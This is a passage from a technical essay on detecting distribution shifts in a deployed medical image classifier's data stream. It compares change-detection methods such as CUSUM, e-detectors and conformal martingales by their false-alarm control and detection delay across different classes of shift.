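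Ramdas's detector for a known P employs infinitely many gamblers. It starts from a list of events that together determine a distribution, such as all finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints. If Q differs from P, it must give at least one event on the list a different probability, and a gambler who bets on that event with a suitable stake will grow rich. Since nobody knows which gambler that is, the detector divides each fresh unit among all of them in fixed shares that add up to 1. If the successful gambler has share w and gains g natural-log units per observation on average, the total reaches γ after about

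(ln γ + ln(1/w)) / g

observations. Neither w nor g depends on γ, so the delay is proportional to ln γ for every fixed Q.

A common bound fails because of the share w. Its effect is small for the sine shifts, where spreading the money over 10⁸ frequencies only about triples the delay.

The delay is much longer for the coin-toss shifts. With 10⁸ cells there are 2^50,000,000 patterns, so some pattern has a share of at most 2^−50,000,000. A gambler who knows the right pattern gains 0.219 units per observation on average, but starts with so little money that the formula gives a delay of about 158 million observations. The clock has a shorter delay. Ramdas mixes a randomised clock into the detector, which keeps both the average run length and the expected delay below (1 + η)γ + 1 for any chosen η above zero. So for these patterns the detector "works" in the sense that its expected delay is guaranteed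 to be little more than γ, which the operator could also get by ignoring the data.

### Betting without knowing the pre-change distribution

If P may be any distribution, no bet on a single observation can make money. The factor f(x) must average at most 1 under every distribution, including the one that always produces x, so f(x) can never exceed 1. The gambler therefore has to bet on how the observations compare with each other.

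A conformal p-value is such a comparison. For the nth observation, it is the fraction of the first n observations that lie below it, with ties broken at random. If 970 of the hospital's first 1,000 scans score lower than the thousandth, its p-value is between 0.970 and 0.971. Without a shift, the newest observation is equally likely to take any rank, and its rank does not depend on the order of the earlier ones. The p-values are therefore independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever P is. Any nonnegative function f(p) that averages 1 over that interval is a fair bet, and the gambler's running wealth is a conformal martingale. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced the idea in 2003. It gives distribution-free control of false alarms, but for most of the time since, researchers judged how quickly it detects shifts mainly by simulation.

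Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the standard versions can be very slow. Under α-control, the delay can grow in proportion to the time before the shift. For instance, with the bet f(p) = 0.15 × p^(−0.85), the gambler's wealth falls by an average of 1.05 log units per unshifted observation, so after 2,000 observations the gambler has about 2,100 log units to recover. Under γ-control, the delay can be of order √γ. Their example pairs a bet on high ranks with a shift that moves observations towards the middle, where that bet loses.

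### Restarts and learned scores

Their own detector handles the falling wealth by restarting, as an e-detector does. A new bet begins before every observation, so one begins right after the shift and carries no old losses. For γ-control, each new bet starts with a full unit of wealth. For α-control, the kth bet starts with a share that shrinks slightly faster than 1/k, so that the shares add up to 1.

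The direction of the bet is the harder problem, since nobody knows which ranks will become common. The detector learns this as it goes.

1. Divide the stream into short blocks of about √(ln γ) observations.
2. When a block ends, draw a histogram of its p-values. After a shift, the ranks that Q favours have taller bars.
3. Throughout the next block, reorder the rank positions so that those under the tallest bars become the highest.
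4. Bet that the reordered ranks will be high, spreading the money over a fixed list of increasing functions.

The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the detector chooses the new order before it sees the next observation, and shuffling the positions of a uniform rank leaves it uniform. But the histogram must use earlier ranks, not the earlier observations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give the example of a score that is 0 for every value already seen and 1 for any other. With continuous data, the latest observation would always rank highest, whether or not there was a shift.

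In the delay theorem, P and Q are fixed while γ grows. The number of observations before the shift, ν, must also grow, much faster than ln γ but much more slowly than γ. Then, for every A above 1/KL, the probability of an alarm within A × ln γ observations after the shift tends to 1. A version of the detector with a built-in clock has an average delay of ln γ / KL to first order, and no detector under the same false-alarm limits can improve on that, even one designed for P and Q. The theorem requires the KL divergence to be finite, which excludes some shifts, including the update that rounds continuous scores to six decimal places.

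The theorem doesn't say how large γ must be before the formula is accurate, and the answer depends on the pair. The histogram gives some idea, because its number of bars is at most the largest power of two that does not exceed (ln γ)^(1/8). At γ = 10,000 this root is 1.32, so the histogram has one bar and cannot reorder anything. A second bar requires ln γ to reach 2⁸ = 256, or γ above 10¹¹¹. Two bars are enough to detect the sine shift with n = 1. With n = 2, each of the two bars would cover exactly one peak and one trough, so the detector needs four bars, which requires ln γ to reach 65,536.

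At any γ an operator might choose, the detector in the theorem has learned nothing and simply bets that scores will rise. An operator can use more bars and still control false alarms, but the theorem no longer gives the delay. The detector also takes a lot of computation, since the algorithm as written makes about 50 million updates at the 10,000th observation. For images, the optimality result requires losslessly encoding each image as a single number, and an ordinary shift would probably look like a very fine pattern under that encoding.

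The theorem is still correct and interesting, but it is about what is possible in the limit, which is not the question a hospital faces when choosing a monitor.

### What the simulations tested

In their simulations, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas test the restarts but not the learned scores. They use a fixed bet, α = 0.05, and a shift from N(0,1) to N(1.2,1), with 50 streams for each shift time. They monitor each stream for five times as long after the shift as before it.

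| Observations before the shift | Shifts detected, with restarts | Median delay, with restarts | Shifts detected, without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 28% | none (most streams had no alarm) | 0% |
| 500 | 68% | 37.5 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 37 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 38.5 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 34.5 | 0% |

Restarting clearly matters a great deal, but the delay is still well above the theoretical ln ν / KL, which is only about 11 observations for ν = 2,000 and the KL divergence of 0.72 here. Some of the excess arises because the fixed bet doesn't match the shift, and some because the detector is more conservative than required. Among 1,000 unshifted streams of 2,000 observations each, the restarted detector raised a false alarm in 0.1%, against the permitted 5%.

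The first row is the most worrying for a new deployment. A shift of 1.2 standard deviations is large, yet 72% of streams had no alarm in the 1,250 observations after it. Each p-value compares the newest observation with all the earlier ones, including those from after the shift. If the detector doesn't raise the alarm quickly, the shifted data become part of the baseline, and the evidence of a shift weakens.

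### When the clean data run out

Their Proposition 3.1 shows that this weakness is general. Suppose a detector's false-alarm probability is at most α for every possible P. Then for any P, any fixed shift time ν, and any ε > 0, there is a shift that the detector catches with probability at most α + ε, even if it runs forever.

For the proof, let Q be a mixture that draws from P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution R with probability ε. Suppose the first ν observations in one stream come from P and the rest from Q, while every observation in a second stream comes from Q. The second stream has no shift, so the detector raises an alarm there with probability at most α. The streams' distributions differ only for the first ν observations, so one can generate the streams together in a way that makes them differ with probability at most νε. The probability of detecting the shift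 is therefore at most α + νε. With α at 0.05, ν at 1,000 and ε at 0.00001, it is at most 0.06.

Waiting longer doesn't help, because the data after the shift are informative about Q and add nothing to what the detector knows about P. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, prove the matching result for a detector that starts with m clean observations and then faces shifted data immediately. Its probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α plus the total variation distance between m draws from P and m draws from Q. For a shift from N(0,1) to N(μ,1) they give a sharper ceiling,

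Φ(√m × |μ| − z),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. With 100 clean observations, no distribution-free detector can catch a shift of 0.2 with probability above 64%, or a shift of 0.1 with probability above 26%. With 1,000, the ceiling for a shift of 0.1 rises to 94%.

Setting a minimum shift size helps here, unlike in the earlier theorem about delay. If Q is at least some fixed distance from P, the ceiling on the probability of detection approaches 1 as m grows. But this ceiling covers detection at any time, however late, and fine patterns can still delay the alarm.

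A continuing supply of clean data removes the barrier. Ramdas considers a stream of independent pairs whose two members have the same distribution before the shift and different ones after it. A single detector then has a delay proportional to ln γ for every fixed pair of distributions, without being given either, though the constant depends on the two distributions. A hospital could try this by keeping one old scanner in service and pairing each scan from the new machine with one from the old, as long as the two machines scan similar patients.

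### A delay bound that shows its blind spots

Kuang and Xia's own detector compares every live observation with the same m clean ones, so shifted data never enter the reference sample. The ranks are no longer independent, however. The clean scores divide the number line into m + 1 gaps, and if several live scores have landed in one gap, that gap probably has a high probability under P and will attract more. Kuang and Xia show that, without a shift, observation t lands in gap j with probability

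(1 + Nⱼ) / (m + t),

where Nⱼ is the number of earlier live observations in that gap. This holds for every P, so a gambler can bet at exactly fair odds, and Ville's inequality again keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α.

What the gambler bets on is a feature, which is a function h(u) of an observation's position u in the clean distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The order feature, u − 1/2, responds when scores generally rise or fall. The dispersion feature, |2u − 1| − 1/2, responds when they move towards the extremes or the middle. The feature gap Δ is the average of h after the shift, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If the shift comes at once and m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − β the delay is at most a constant times

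ln(e/(αβ|Δ|)) / Δ².

The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so the bound shows how the number of scans scales but not the number itself. An operator can still calculate Δ for any shift of concern, and the bound doesn't cover shifts for which Δ is zero. For a change from N(0,1) to N(0,1.5²), Δ is zero with the order feature and 0.13 with the dispersion feature. In simulations with m = 1,000, the order version almost never detected this change within 1,000 observations, while the dispersion version almost always did. Averaging the two gamblers' wealth covers both kinds of shift and reduces the evidence by at most ln 2 units.

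For the sine shifts, which get finer as n grows, the order feature has a gap of 1/(2πn), so the delay bound grows at least as fast as n². The dispersion feature has no gap. A feature shaped like the sine itself has a gap of 1/4 for every n, which keeps the delay bound constant. However, this feature gets steeper as n grows, and the theorem then requires the amount of clean data, m, to grow in proportion to n².

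A narrow detector can be very good at detecting the shifts it covers. Kuang and Xia monitored an image classifier's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities, under 15 kinds of severe image corruption. With only 20 clean images for reference, the order version had detected 80% of the shifts after 28 corrupted images. The version that averages both features took 40 images to reach 80%, and a standard conformal martingale took 176.

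### A detector can be "universal" and take seventeen months

*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) reports that a "universal" detector exists for unsupervised drift, meaning a change in the distribution of the data as such, but that none exists for supervised drift, its term for concept shift. A detector is universal if, in the limit as the sample grows, its worst-case false-alarm probability is strictly lower than its worst-case detection probability. The worst case for false alarms is taken over all unchanging streams at each sample size, before the limit. For detection, the limit is taken for each drifting stream separately, and the worst case is the lowest of those limits.

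This guarantee is uniform for false alarms but only pointwise for detection, and it doesn't bound the detection delay. The sample also grows in an unusual way. In the paper's main example, time runs from 0 to 1 and a larger sample covers the same period more densely, so there is more data both before and after the change. A hospital that takes 500 scans a day can't enlarge its sample this way, because it can't collect more scans from days that have passed.

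Such a definition is weak enough that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test meets it, even though that test checks only the largest gap from P and can miss a fine pattern. With P known and a batch of m shifted observations, the test at level 0.01 rejects when the gap exceeds about 1.63/√m, a threshold that follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. The true gap for a sine shift is 1/(πn). For any fixed n, the threshold falls below this gap once m is large enough, so the probability of detecting the shift tends to 1 as m grows, while the false-alarm probability stays at or below 0.01.

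The threshold falls below the gap when m reaches about 26n².

| Peaks n | True gap | Observations needed | Time at 500 scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 26 | just over an hour |
| 10 | 0.0318 | 2,600 | 5 days |
| 100 | 0.00318 | 261,000 | 17 months |

Even then, the test detects the shift only about half the time or somewhat more. By the same inequality, four times as many observations guarantee a detection probability of 99%. A CUSUM detector designed for the right n would need only about 30 observations in every row. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does detect every sine shift, but for n = 1,000 it would need 26 million scans, or about 143 years.

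### Questions to put to the claim

A vendor or a paper that offers detection of any shift should be able to answer the following.

1. Is there one delay bound for all the shifts, or one for each? Ramdas gives an exact criterion, for detectors that also limit early false alarms to n/γ. A uniform delay bound that grows more slowly than γ exists if and only if some single test, on a fixed number of observations, has a lowest rejection probability over all the covered shifts that exceeds its highest over the permitted pre-change distributions. Ask to see that test.
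2. What has to grow before the stated delay applies, and what is its value in this deployment? If the answer is γ, ask for the delay at the γ that the operator will actually use.
3. How many clean observations does the detector need, and do any shifted ones get mixed in with them later? A figure for a shift after 2,000 clean scans may be useless in the first week.
4. What does the delay bound divide by? If it is a feature gap, or the KL divergence between scores, work it out for two or three changes that would do real harm. A result near zero means that the guarantee is empty for that change.
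5. Did the experiments run the detector that the theorem describes, with the same settings?

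## Choosing a shift class and computing its delay

An operator who wants a useful delay bound has to decide which shifts it should cover. Common classes range from a short list of known shifts to all sufficiently smooth densities. For each class, the operator can work out the delay before deployment, as well as what happens if the real shift lies outside the class. The examples use an average run length γ of 10,000 unless stated otherwise.

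### A list of known shifts

Suppose the hospital's engineers have listed 20 faults that would affect the classifier and simulated each one's effect on the confidence scores. They don't know which fault will occur, but they can run a CUSUM detector for each one and combine the results. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014) analyses the following rule for a list of N shifts.

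1. Update the CUSUM total for each shift on the list.
2. Raise e to the power of each total, which turns it back into a likelihood ratio.
3. Average the N results.
4. Raise the alarm when the average reaches γ.

The average run length is still at least γ, because an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, as Shin and colleagues point out. Giving each shift one Nth of the weight in effect raises the threshold from ln γ to ln γ + ln N, so the delay is about

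(ln γ + ln N) / KL.

If each of the 20 faults has a KL divergence of 0.5, the delay is 24 observations, compared with 18 for a fault known in advance. For the list of 10⁸ sine shifts, the same formula gives the 90 observations found earlier.

Fellouris and Sokolov's simulations agree fairly well with this formula. They simulated five sensors whose readings were N(0,1) until the mean rose to 1 in an unknown subset, which could be any of 31. With γ at 100,000 and two sensors affected, a CUSUM detector given the affected pair took 10.6 observations on average and the mixture took 13.5. The KL divergence is 1 in this case and ln 31 is 3.4, so the formula predicts 3.4 extra observations, and the mixture needed 2.8.

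The weights need not be equal. A shift with weight p adds ln(1/p) to the threshold instead of ln N, which matters when the list is long. With 100 sensors there are about 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and with equal weights a change in a single sensor would take 157 observations to detect. If the operator puts half the weight on the 100 single-sensor changes, that delay falls to 29, while the threshold for every other subset rises by only ln 2. Fellouris and Sokolov show that, for independent sensors and suitable weights, the average over all subsets reduces to a product with one factor per sensor, so the operator doesn't have to run 2¹⁰⁰ detectors.

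Setting each shift's threshold in proportion to its KL divergence gives all shifts the same delay. Fellouris and Sokolov show that this works badly when exactly one sensor changes, because the common delay is then that of the shift that is hardest to detect. If that shift has a KL divergence of 0.05, detecting a shift with a divergence of 0.5 takes ten times as long as it should.

Giving a shift a small weight in the mixture adds little to the detection delay, but giving it no weight can prevent fast detection. For the simpler problem of testing, where there is no change point, *Nearly Minimax One-Sided Mixture-Based Sequential Tests* (2011) proves that a mixture's delay stays within a bounded distance of the best possible for every alternative if and only if each alternative has positive weight. For example, if the data follow a sine whose frequency is missing from the list, the likelihood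 ratio for every listed frequency averages 1, as it does when nothing has changed. The argument that protects against false alarms then applies to the shifted data too, so the expected delay is at least γ.

### A family with a minimum size

The operator often knows the kind of change but not its size. If the scores are roughly normal and any rise in their mean of at least 0.5 standard deviations matters, a CUSUM detector designed for the smallest such rise also covers all larger ones.

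Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, state when this works. Suppose we design a CUSUM detector for one member of the class, and every other member makes large values of the detector's evidence at least as likely. Then that member is the least favourable distribution. Any other shift in the class pushes the running total up at least as fast, so the alarm comes no later. No detector can have a shorter worst-case delay over the class, because even a detector designed only for the least favourable shift can't detect that shift faster. Under some continuity conditions, the result is exact for Lorden's criterion at every γ.

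The drawback is that large shifts take longer to detect than they need to. Unnikrishnan and colleagues simulated a class with means from 0.1 to 3 and set γ to 1,000. They compared the CUSUM detector designed for a mean of 0.1 with the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, which at each step uses whichever mean in the class best fits the recent data.

| Detector | Delay for a mean of 0.1 | Mean of 0.2 | Mean of 0.4 | Mean of 0.6 | Mean of 1 |
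|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM that knows the mean | 243 | 112 | 43 | 24 | 11 |
| CUSUM designed for 0.1 | 243 | 117 | 56 | 36 | 22 |
| GLR | 496 | 184 | 57 | 29 | 12 |

The GLR test is close to optimal for a shift of 1 but takes twice as long as the robust detector to detect a shift of 0.1. It is probably the better choice for an operator who mainly fears large shifts, although it requires more computation.

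A mixture of detectors is a compromise that can add less delay. Five CUSUM detectors designed for rises of 0.5, 0.75, 1.125, 1.69 and 2.53 lose at most 4% of the evidence for any rise between 0.5 and 2.5, and combining them loses another ln 5, or about 1.6 units. For a rise of 1, the mixture's delay is about 22 observations, compared with 25 for the single detector designed for 0.5. For a rise of 0.5, the mixture is slower, taking 87 observations compared with 74. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the number of detectors needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between the pre-change and post-change families.

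The operator can also let the detector estimate the new distribution as it goes. Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, predict each observation from the previous ones and use the prediction in place of the density q. The average evidence per observation is then the usual KL divergence minus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the prediction. If the prediction is a normal distribution centred on the mean of m post-change observations, this loss is 1/(2m). Widening its variance to 1 + 1/m, to allow for the error in the mean, reduces the loss to ½ ln(1 + 1/m). With the wider variance, the losses over the first 20 shifted observations add up to ½ ln 20, or 1.5 units, which is less than the loss from the five-member mixture. Because the number of recent observations that came after the shift is unknown, Halme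 and colleagues combine predictions from windows of several lengths and give more weight to those that have recently predicted well.

### When the shift is smaller than the design

Unnikrishnan and colleagues also give a formula for a detector designed for the wrong shift. Its delay is at most about ln γ divided by

KL(true shift, P) − KL(true shift, design),

where the first term is the usual divergence of the post-change distribution from P, and the second is its divergence from the distribution the designer had in mind. For normal scores and a design of 0.5, this difference is 0.5 × (θ − 0.25). A true shift of 0.4 takes about 123 observations, only slightly more than the 115 that an ideal detector would need. At 0.3 the figures are 368 and 205.

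For a shift of 0.25, half the design value, the running total no longer rises on average, but it can still reach the threshold by chance after roughly (9.2/0.5)² = 340 observations. For smaller shifts, the total tends to fall, and the delay grows like a power of γ instead of like its logarithm. If the scores fall, the detector takes even longer to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. Averaging one detector for rises with one for falls fixes this, and for a shift of size 0.5 it adds ln 2 / 0.125, or about 6 observations, to the delay.

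A shift class with a minimum size can still include distributions that aren't perfectly normal and shifts that develop over time. In another example, Unnikrishnan and colleagues let an arbitrary distribution generate 5% of the observations, both before and after a shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1). The CUSUM detector built from the least favourable pair limits how much evidence a single observation can contribute. With γ at 1,000, its delay on clean data is 15.1 observations, compared with 10.5 for a detector that assumes no contamination. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) reports that a CUSUM detector built on least favourable distributions remains exactly minimax when the distributions keep changing, as long as they stay within their classes. This would cover a slowly degrading lens once its effect has passed the minimum size.

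The class can also come from data. If the hospital has a few dozen scans from a trial of the new scanner, it can include every distribution close to that sample in Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) shows that a CUSUM detector for the least favourable member of the class is minimax to first order as γ grows.

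Least favourable distributions also help in choosing what to measure. Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, consider an intruder alarm with a microphone and a camera. They rank the microphone higher if the hardest intruder to hear is still fairly audible but the hardest to see is almost invisible on a deteriorating camera. The camera might well do better against the actual intruder, but the worst-case guarantee depends on the intruder hardest for each sensor to detect.

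### A bounded quantity whose mean rises

Many quantities don't follow a convenient distribution but always fall within a known range. For example, the hospital can record 1 for each scan with a confirmed diagnosis if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. It might accept an average error rate of up to 5% and want an alarm if the average reaches 10%. The pre-change class then contains every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with a mean of at most 0.05, and the shift class contains every distribution on that interval with a mean of at least 0.10.

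*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, by Ram and Ramdas, shows that the best possible delay is then ln γ / KL_inf to first order. Here KL_inf is the smallest KL divergence of Q from any permitted pre-change distribution.

To see what KL_inf measures, suppose that after the shift every score is exactly 0.10. The closest permitted explanation is a distribution that produces 0.10 half the time and 0 otherwise, since its mean is 0.05. Each new score of 0.10 has probability ½ under this explanation, so KL_inf is ln 2 and the delay is about 13 observations. For right-or-wrong data with error rate q after the shift and a limit of m before it,

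KL_inf = q ln(q/m) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − m)).

A rise from 5% to 10% gives 0.0207, so the delay is 9.21/0.0207, or about 446 observations. The mean moves by the same amount as in the constant example, but individual errors are far noisier.

A bet achieves this delay. Each observation x multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(x/m − 1), where λ lies between 0 and 1. This factor averages at most 1 whenever the mean of x is at most m. For a rise to 10%, the best λ is 0.053, which doubles the wealth after each error and reduces it by about 5% after each correct diagnosis.

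This bet bounds the expected delay for every shift in the class. The logarithm of the factor is concave in x, so among distributions with a given mean, its average is lowest when every observation is 0 or 1. A higher mean raises the average. The gambler therefore gains at least 0.0207 units per observation on average, whatever the post-change distribution, and overshoots the threshold by at most ln 2. If the detector starts a new bet before each observation, its expected delay is at most (9.21 + 0.69)/0.0207, or about 480 observations.

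The table shows what happens at other error rates, starting from a limit of 5%.

| Error rate after the shift | KL_inf | Delay with the best bet | Delay with the bet designed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00099 | 9,284 | no useful bound |
| 8% | 0.0081 | 1,140 | 1,613 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 446 | 446 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 66 | 97 |

Below an error rate of about 7.2%, the bet designed for 10% loses money on average. Ram and Ramdas mix infinitely many bets so that they don't have to choose λ. A mixture of three bets, designed for 8%, 10% and 20%, would cover most of the error rates in the table, but it would need to gain an extra ln 3 units, which takes about 53 more observations at 10%.

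These delays count confirmed diagnoses. If the hospital receives only 20 a day, 446 of them take more than three weeks.

Ram and Ramdas also prove that their mixture is optimal, to first order as γ grows, uniformly over all post-change means at least some distance Δ above m. In that class, KL_inf is at least 2Δ². This bound is convenient for a quick estimate but can overestimate the delay. For a rise of 0.05 it gives 1,842 observations, four times the correct figure, because it also covers data with a 50% error rate, which are much noisier.

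All of this assumes the operator can state an acceptable mean in advance. Saha and Ramdas (2026) drop this assumption in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. Their method works without knowing the mean before or after the shift, for data whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the shift comes late enough, the delay is, to first order, at most ln γ divided by (change in mean)²/(2σ²). An immediate shift cannot be detected in this setting because the data look exactly like an unchanging stream with the new mean.

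Some limit on extreme values is still essential. Without one, a distribution could stay the same for all but one observation in a million and raise its mean through that one enormous value, so every detector would have to wait for it. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection*, require only that the variance stay below a known σ² and the mean within a known region. If rare values with probability p raise the mean by Δ, they add about Δ²/p to the variance, so p must be at least about Δ²/σ². The wait for the first such value is then at most about σ²/Δ² observations. Their detector limits how much each observation can affect its estimate of the mean, and it also works in many dimensions. They report that specialised methods do better when the data are binary or have light tails, so an operator who knows that the data are of either kind should use one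 of those methods.

### A gap that simple events reveal

An operator might want to catch more than a rise in the mean, such as a wider spread of scores or a cluster of unusually low ones, without listing every possibility. Requiring a minimum total variation distance would cover these changes, but also the fine patterns that no detector can find in time. Requiring a minimum Kolmogorov distance (the largest gap, over all x, between the probabilities of a score of at most x before and after the change) excludes those patterns and keeps most of the coverage.

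The difference is in how many events' probabilities must be estimated at once. For events of the form "at most x", the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest error over all x. With m observations, the probability that some observed frequency differs from its true probability by more than c is at most 2 exp(−2mc²), whatever the distribution. No such bound holds over all events. If P is continuous, the set of the m observed values has an observed frequency of 1 but a probability of 0 under P. The largest error over all events is therefore always 1, the maximum possible, even when nothing has changed.

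This inequality gives a detector with an explicit bound. Suppose P is known and the minimum gap is 0.1.

1. Divide the scores into blocks of 500.
2. At the end of each block, find the largest gap between the observed frequencies and P.
3. Raise the alarm if this gap exceeds 0.061.

Without a shift, a block produces an alarm with probability at most 0.05, so the average run length is at least 500/0.05 = 10,000 observations. After a shift with a gap of 0.1 or more, each full block produces an alarm with probability at least 0.57. Even if the shift arrives just after a block has started, the expected delay is at most about 1,400 observations, or just under three days of scans. This bound holds for every shift in the class, whatever its shape. However, the class includes only sine shifts with one, two or three peaks, because the gap for n peaks is 1/(πn).

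The Kolmogorov distance relies on ordering observations from low to high, so it does not suit images or long vectors. Kernel distances do not need an order. A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar x and y are. For example, it may equal 1 when x and y coincide and fall towards 0 as they move apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between P and Q is the average similarity of two draws from P, plus that of two draws from Q, minus twice the average similarity of one draw from each. For the usual kernels, it is zero only if P and Q are the same.

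If the kernel never exceeds 1, the MMD between m observations and the distribution they came from averages at most 1/√m, in any number of dimensions. A test on blocks therefore gives a uniform bound on the delay that grows roughly as ln γ divided by the square of the minimum MMD. Shin and colleagues suggest building detectors on confidence intervals for such distances that stay valid at every moment. This would remove the need for blocks, but they give no delay bound for it.

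The bound looks independent of dimension because the choice of kernel already determines which shifts count as large. A kernel that varies slowly blurs fine detail, so a pattern of narrow peaks has a tiny MMD even if its total variation distance is large. An operator who sets a minimum MMD of 0.1 should first calculate the MMD for a few harmful changes, since some may fall below that minimum.

### Smooth densities

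A minimum total variation distance can work if the class also limits how quickly the density may vary. For example, the shifts 1 + a sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1 have a total variation distance of a/π and a steepest slope of 2πna. If the distance must be at least ε and the slope at most L, the number of peaks n can be at most L/(2π²ε). With ε at 0.1 and L at 20, that allows ten peaks.

The slope limit lets us treat continuous data as if it had finitely many values. Grouping the data into bins of width ε/L loses at most half of any shift in the class, because the density can't change much within a bin. In d dimensions there are about (L/ε)ᵈ bins. The test for k possible values needs about √k/ε² observations, so for a fixed L the sample size grows as ε^(−(4+d)/2). Balakrishnan and Wasserman study this class in detail and find that bins of equal width can be a poor choice when P is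 far from uniform, so they adapt the widths to P.

Stronger smoothness reduces the sample size further. Fromont and Laurent (2006), in *Adaptive Goodness-of-Fit Tests in a Density Model*, cite the one-dimensional result of Yuri Ingster, in which the smallest shift that a test can reliably detect shrinks as m^(−2s/(4s+1)) with the sample size m. Here s counts, roughly, how many derivatives of the density the class keeps under control, and a slope limit corresponds to s = 1. Turning this around and extending it to d dimensions gives a sample size of order

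ε^(−(4s+d)/(2s)).

The table evaluates this for ε = 0.1, leaving out constant factors.

| Dimensions d | Slope limit only (s = 1) | Two derivatives (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 178 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000,000 | 31,600 |

For a single score, assuming smoothness is a reasonable way to get a wide class with a usable bound. But with only a slope limit, the guarantee is no better than the clock's once there are four dimensions, and in ten it requires ten million observations, or 55 years of scans. The binning argument also multiplies the sample size by L^(d/2), which for L = 20 is about 4.5 in one dimension and 3.2 million in ten.

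The operator's not knowing the exact smoothness matters much less. Fromont and Laurent run tests at many resolutions together and adjust the thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm probability at the required level. This reduces sensitivity as much as dividing the sample size by about √(ln ln m), or 1.5 for 10,000 observations, and Ingster proved that some loss of this order is unavoidable. In Fromont and Laurent's simulations, the combined test did particularly well compared with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test when the true density oscillated, as expected, because a fine oscillation has little effect on the Kolmogorov distance.

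But a slope limit is hard to verify. Rounding the scores to six decimal places violates it, as does a software fault that returns the same score for every tenth patient. The software fault would be easy to detect, but the smoothness theorem gives no bound for it.

### Width against speed

The classes cover different shifts, so for a fair comparison the table gives each class's delay for one shift they can all include, the change from N(0,1) to N(1,1). The first four delays come from the first-order formulas, and the last two are upper bounds.

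| Detector | Shifts covered | Delay for this shift |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for N(1,1) | this one | 18 |
| Mixture of five CUSUM designs | rises of 0.5 to 2.5 | 22 |
| Mixture over a list | 20 listed shifts | 24 |
| CUSUM designed for N(0.5,1) | every rise of at least 0.5 | 25 |
| Kolmogorov test in blocks of 500 | every Kolmogorov gap of at least 0.1 | under 1,000 |
| Clock | every shift | up to 10,000 |

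Widening the class from one shift to a whole family of rises adds only a few observations to the delay. Widening it to the Kolmogorov class adds many more, but much of that increase comes from the long blocks, which the test needs only for the smallest gaps in the class. This shift has a gap of 0.38, and a second copy of the test with blocks of 100 would detect it in under 200 observations, though both copies would need slightly stricter thresholds.

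If a shift is outside the class, the false-alarm guarantee still holds because it concerns only unchanged data, but the delay guarantee no longer applies. The alarm may still come quickly, as it would for the faulty scores that repeat for every tenth patient if the operator's test responds to them. It may also come late, as for a rise of 0.3 when the test was designed for 0.5, or take at least γ observations on average, as for an unlisted sine. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence only against shifts that the monitor would have detected by now.

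Adding a broad detector to a narrow one can catch shifts the narrow one misses, while barely slowing the narrow one. If both are e-detectors, the operator can give the narrow one 90% of the weight and the broad one 10%. The narrow detector then needs ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1, extra units of evidence, which is a fraction of an observation for the shift in the table. The broad detector needs an extra 2.3 units. For a shift that supplies 0.02 units per observation, that adds about 115 observations to a delay that would otherwise be about 460.

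## Checking that the monitored data can show the shift

Every delay bound so far depends on the distribution of the data that the detector receives. Some shifts make a classifier wrong far more often without changing that distribution. The KL divergence is then zero, so ln γ / KL is infinite even for a detector designed for that exact shift.

### When every label flips

Suppose the hospital's classifier is wrong on 5% of scans, and an update to the records system swaps the codes for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The scans have the same distribution as before, and so does everything the classifier computes from them. But the classifier's error rate, measured against the records, is now 95%.

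If a detector receives only scans, its alarm time has the same distribution as it would without the shift. If its false-alarm probability is at most α, then with probability at least 1 − α it never raises an alarm, so its expected delay is infinite. If its average run length is finite, it will raise an alarm eventually, but only by chance. Even a pointwise guarantee is impossible here, unlike with the sine shifts.

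With labels, the same shift is very easy to detect. A CUSUM detector designed for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 95% adds ln 19, or about 2.94, to its statistic for each error. At γ = 10,000, four errors in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

A revised guideline that changes the diagnosis for one scan in ten is just as invisible in the scans as a complete flip. In general, the KL divergence for scans and labels together is the sum of the divergence for the scans alone and the divergence between the new and old label probabilities for a given scan, averaged over the scans that arrive after the shift. A detector without labels can measure only the first part.

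### What a score leaves out

Most monitors watch a score, such as the classifier's confidence, instead of the whole scan. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the KL divergence of a score never exceeds that of the data it is computed from. The two are equal only if the score determines the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). An operator who doesn't know Q can't choose such a score in advance.

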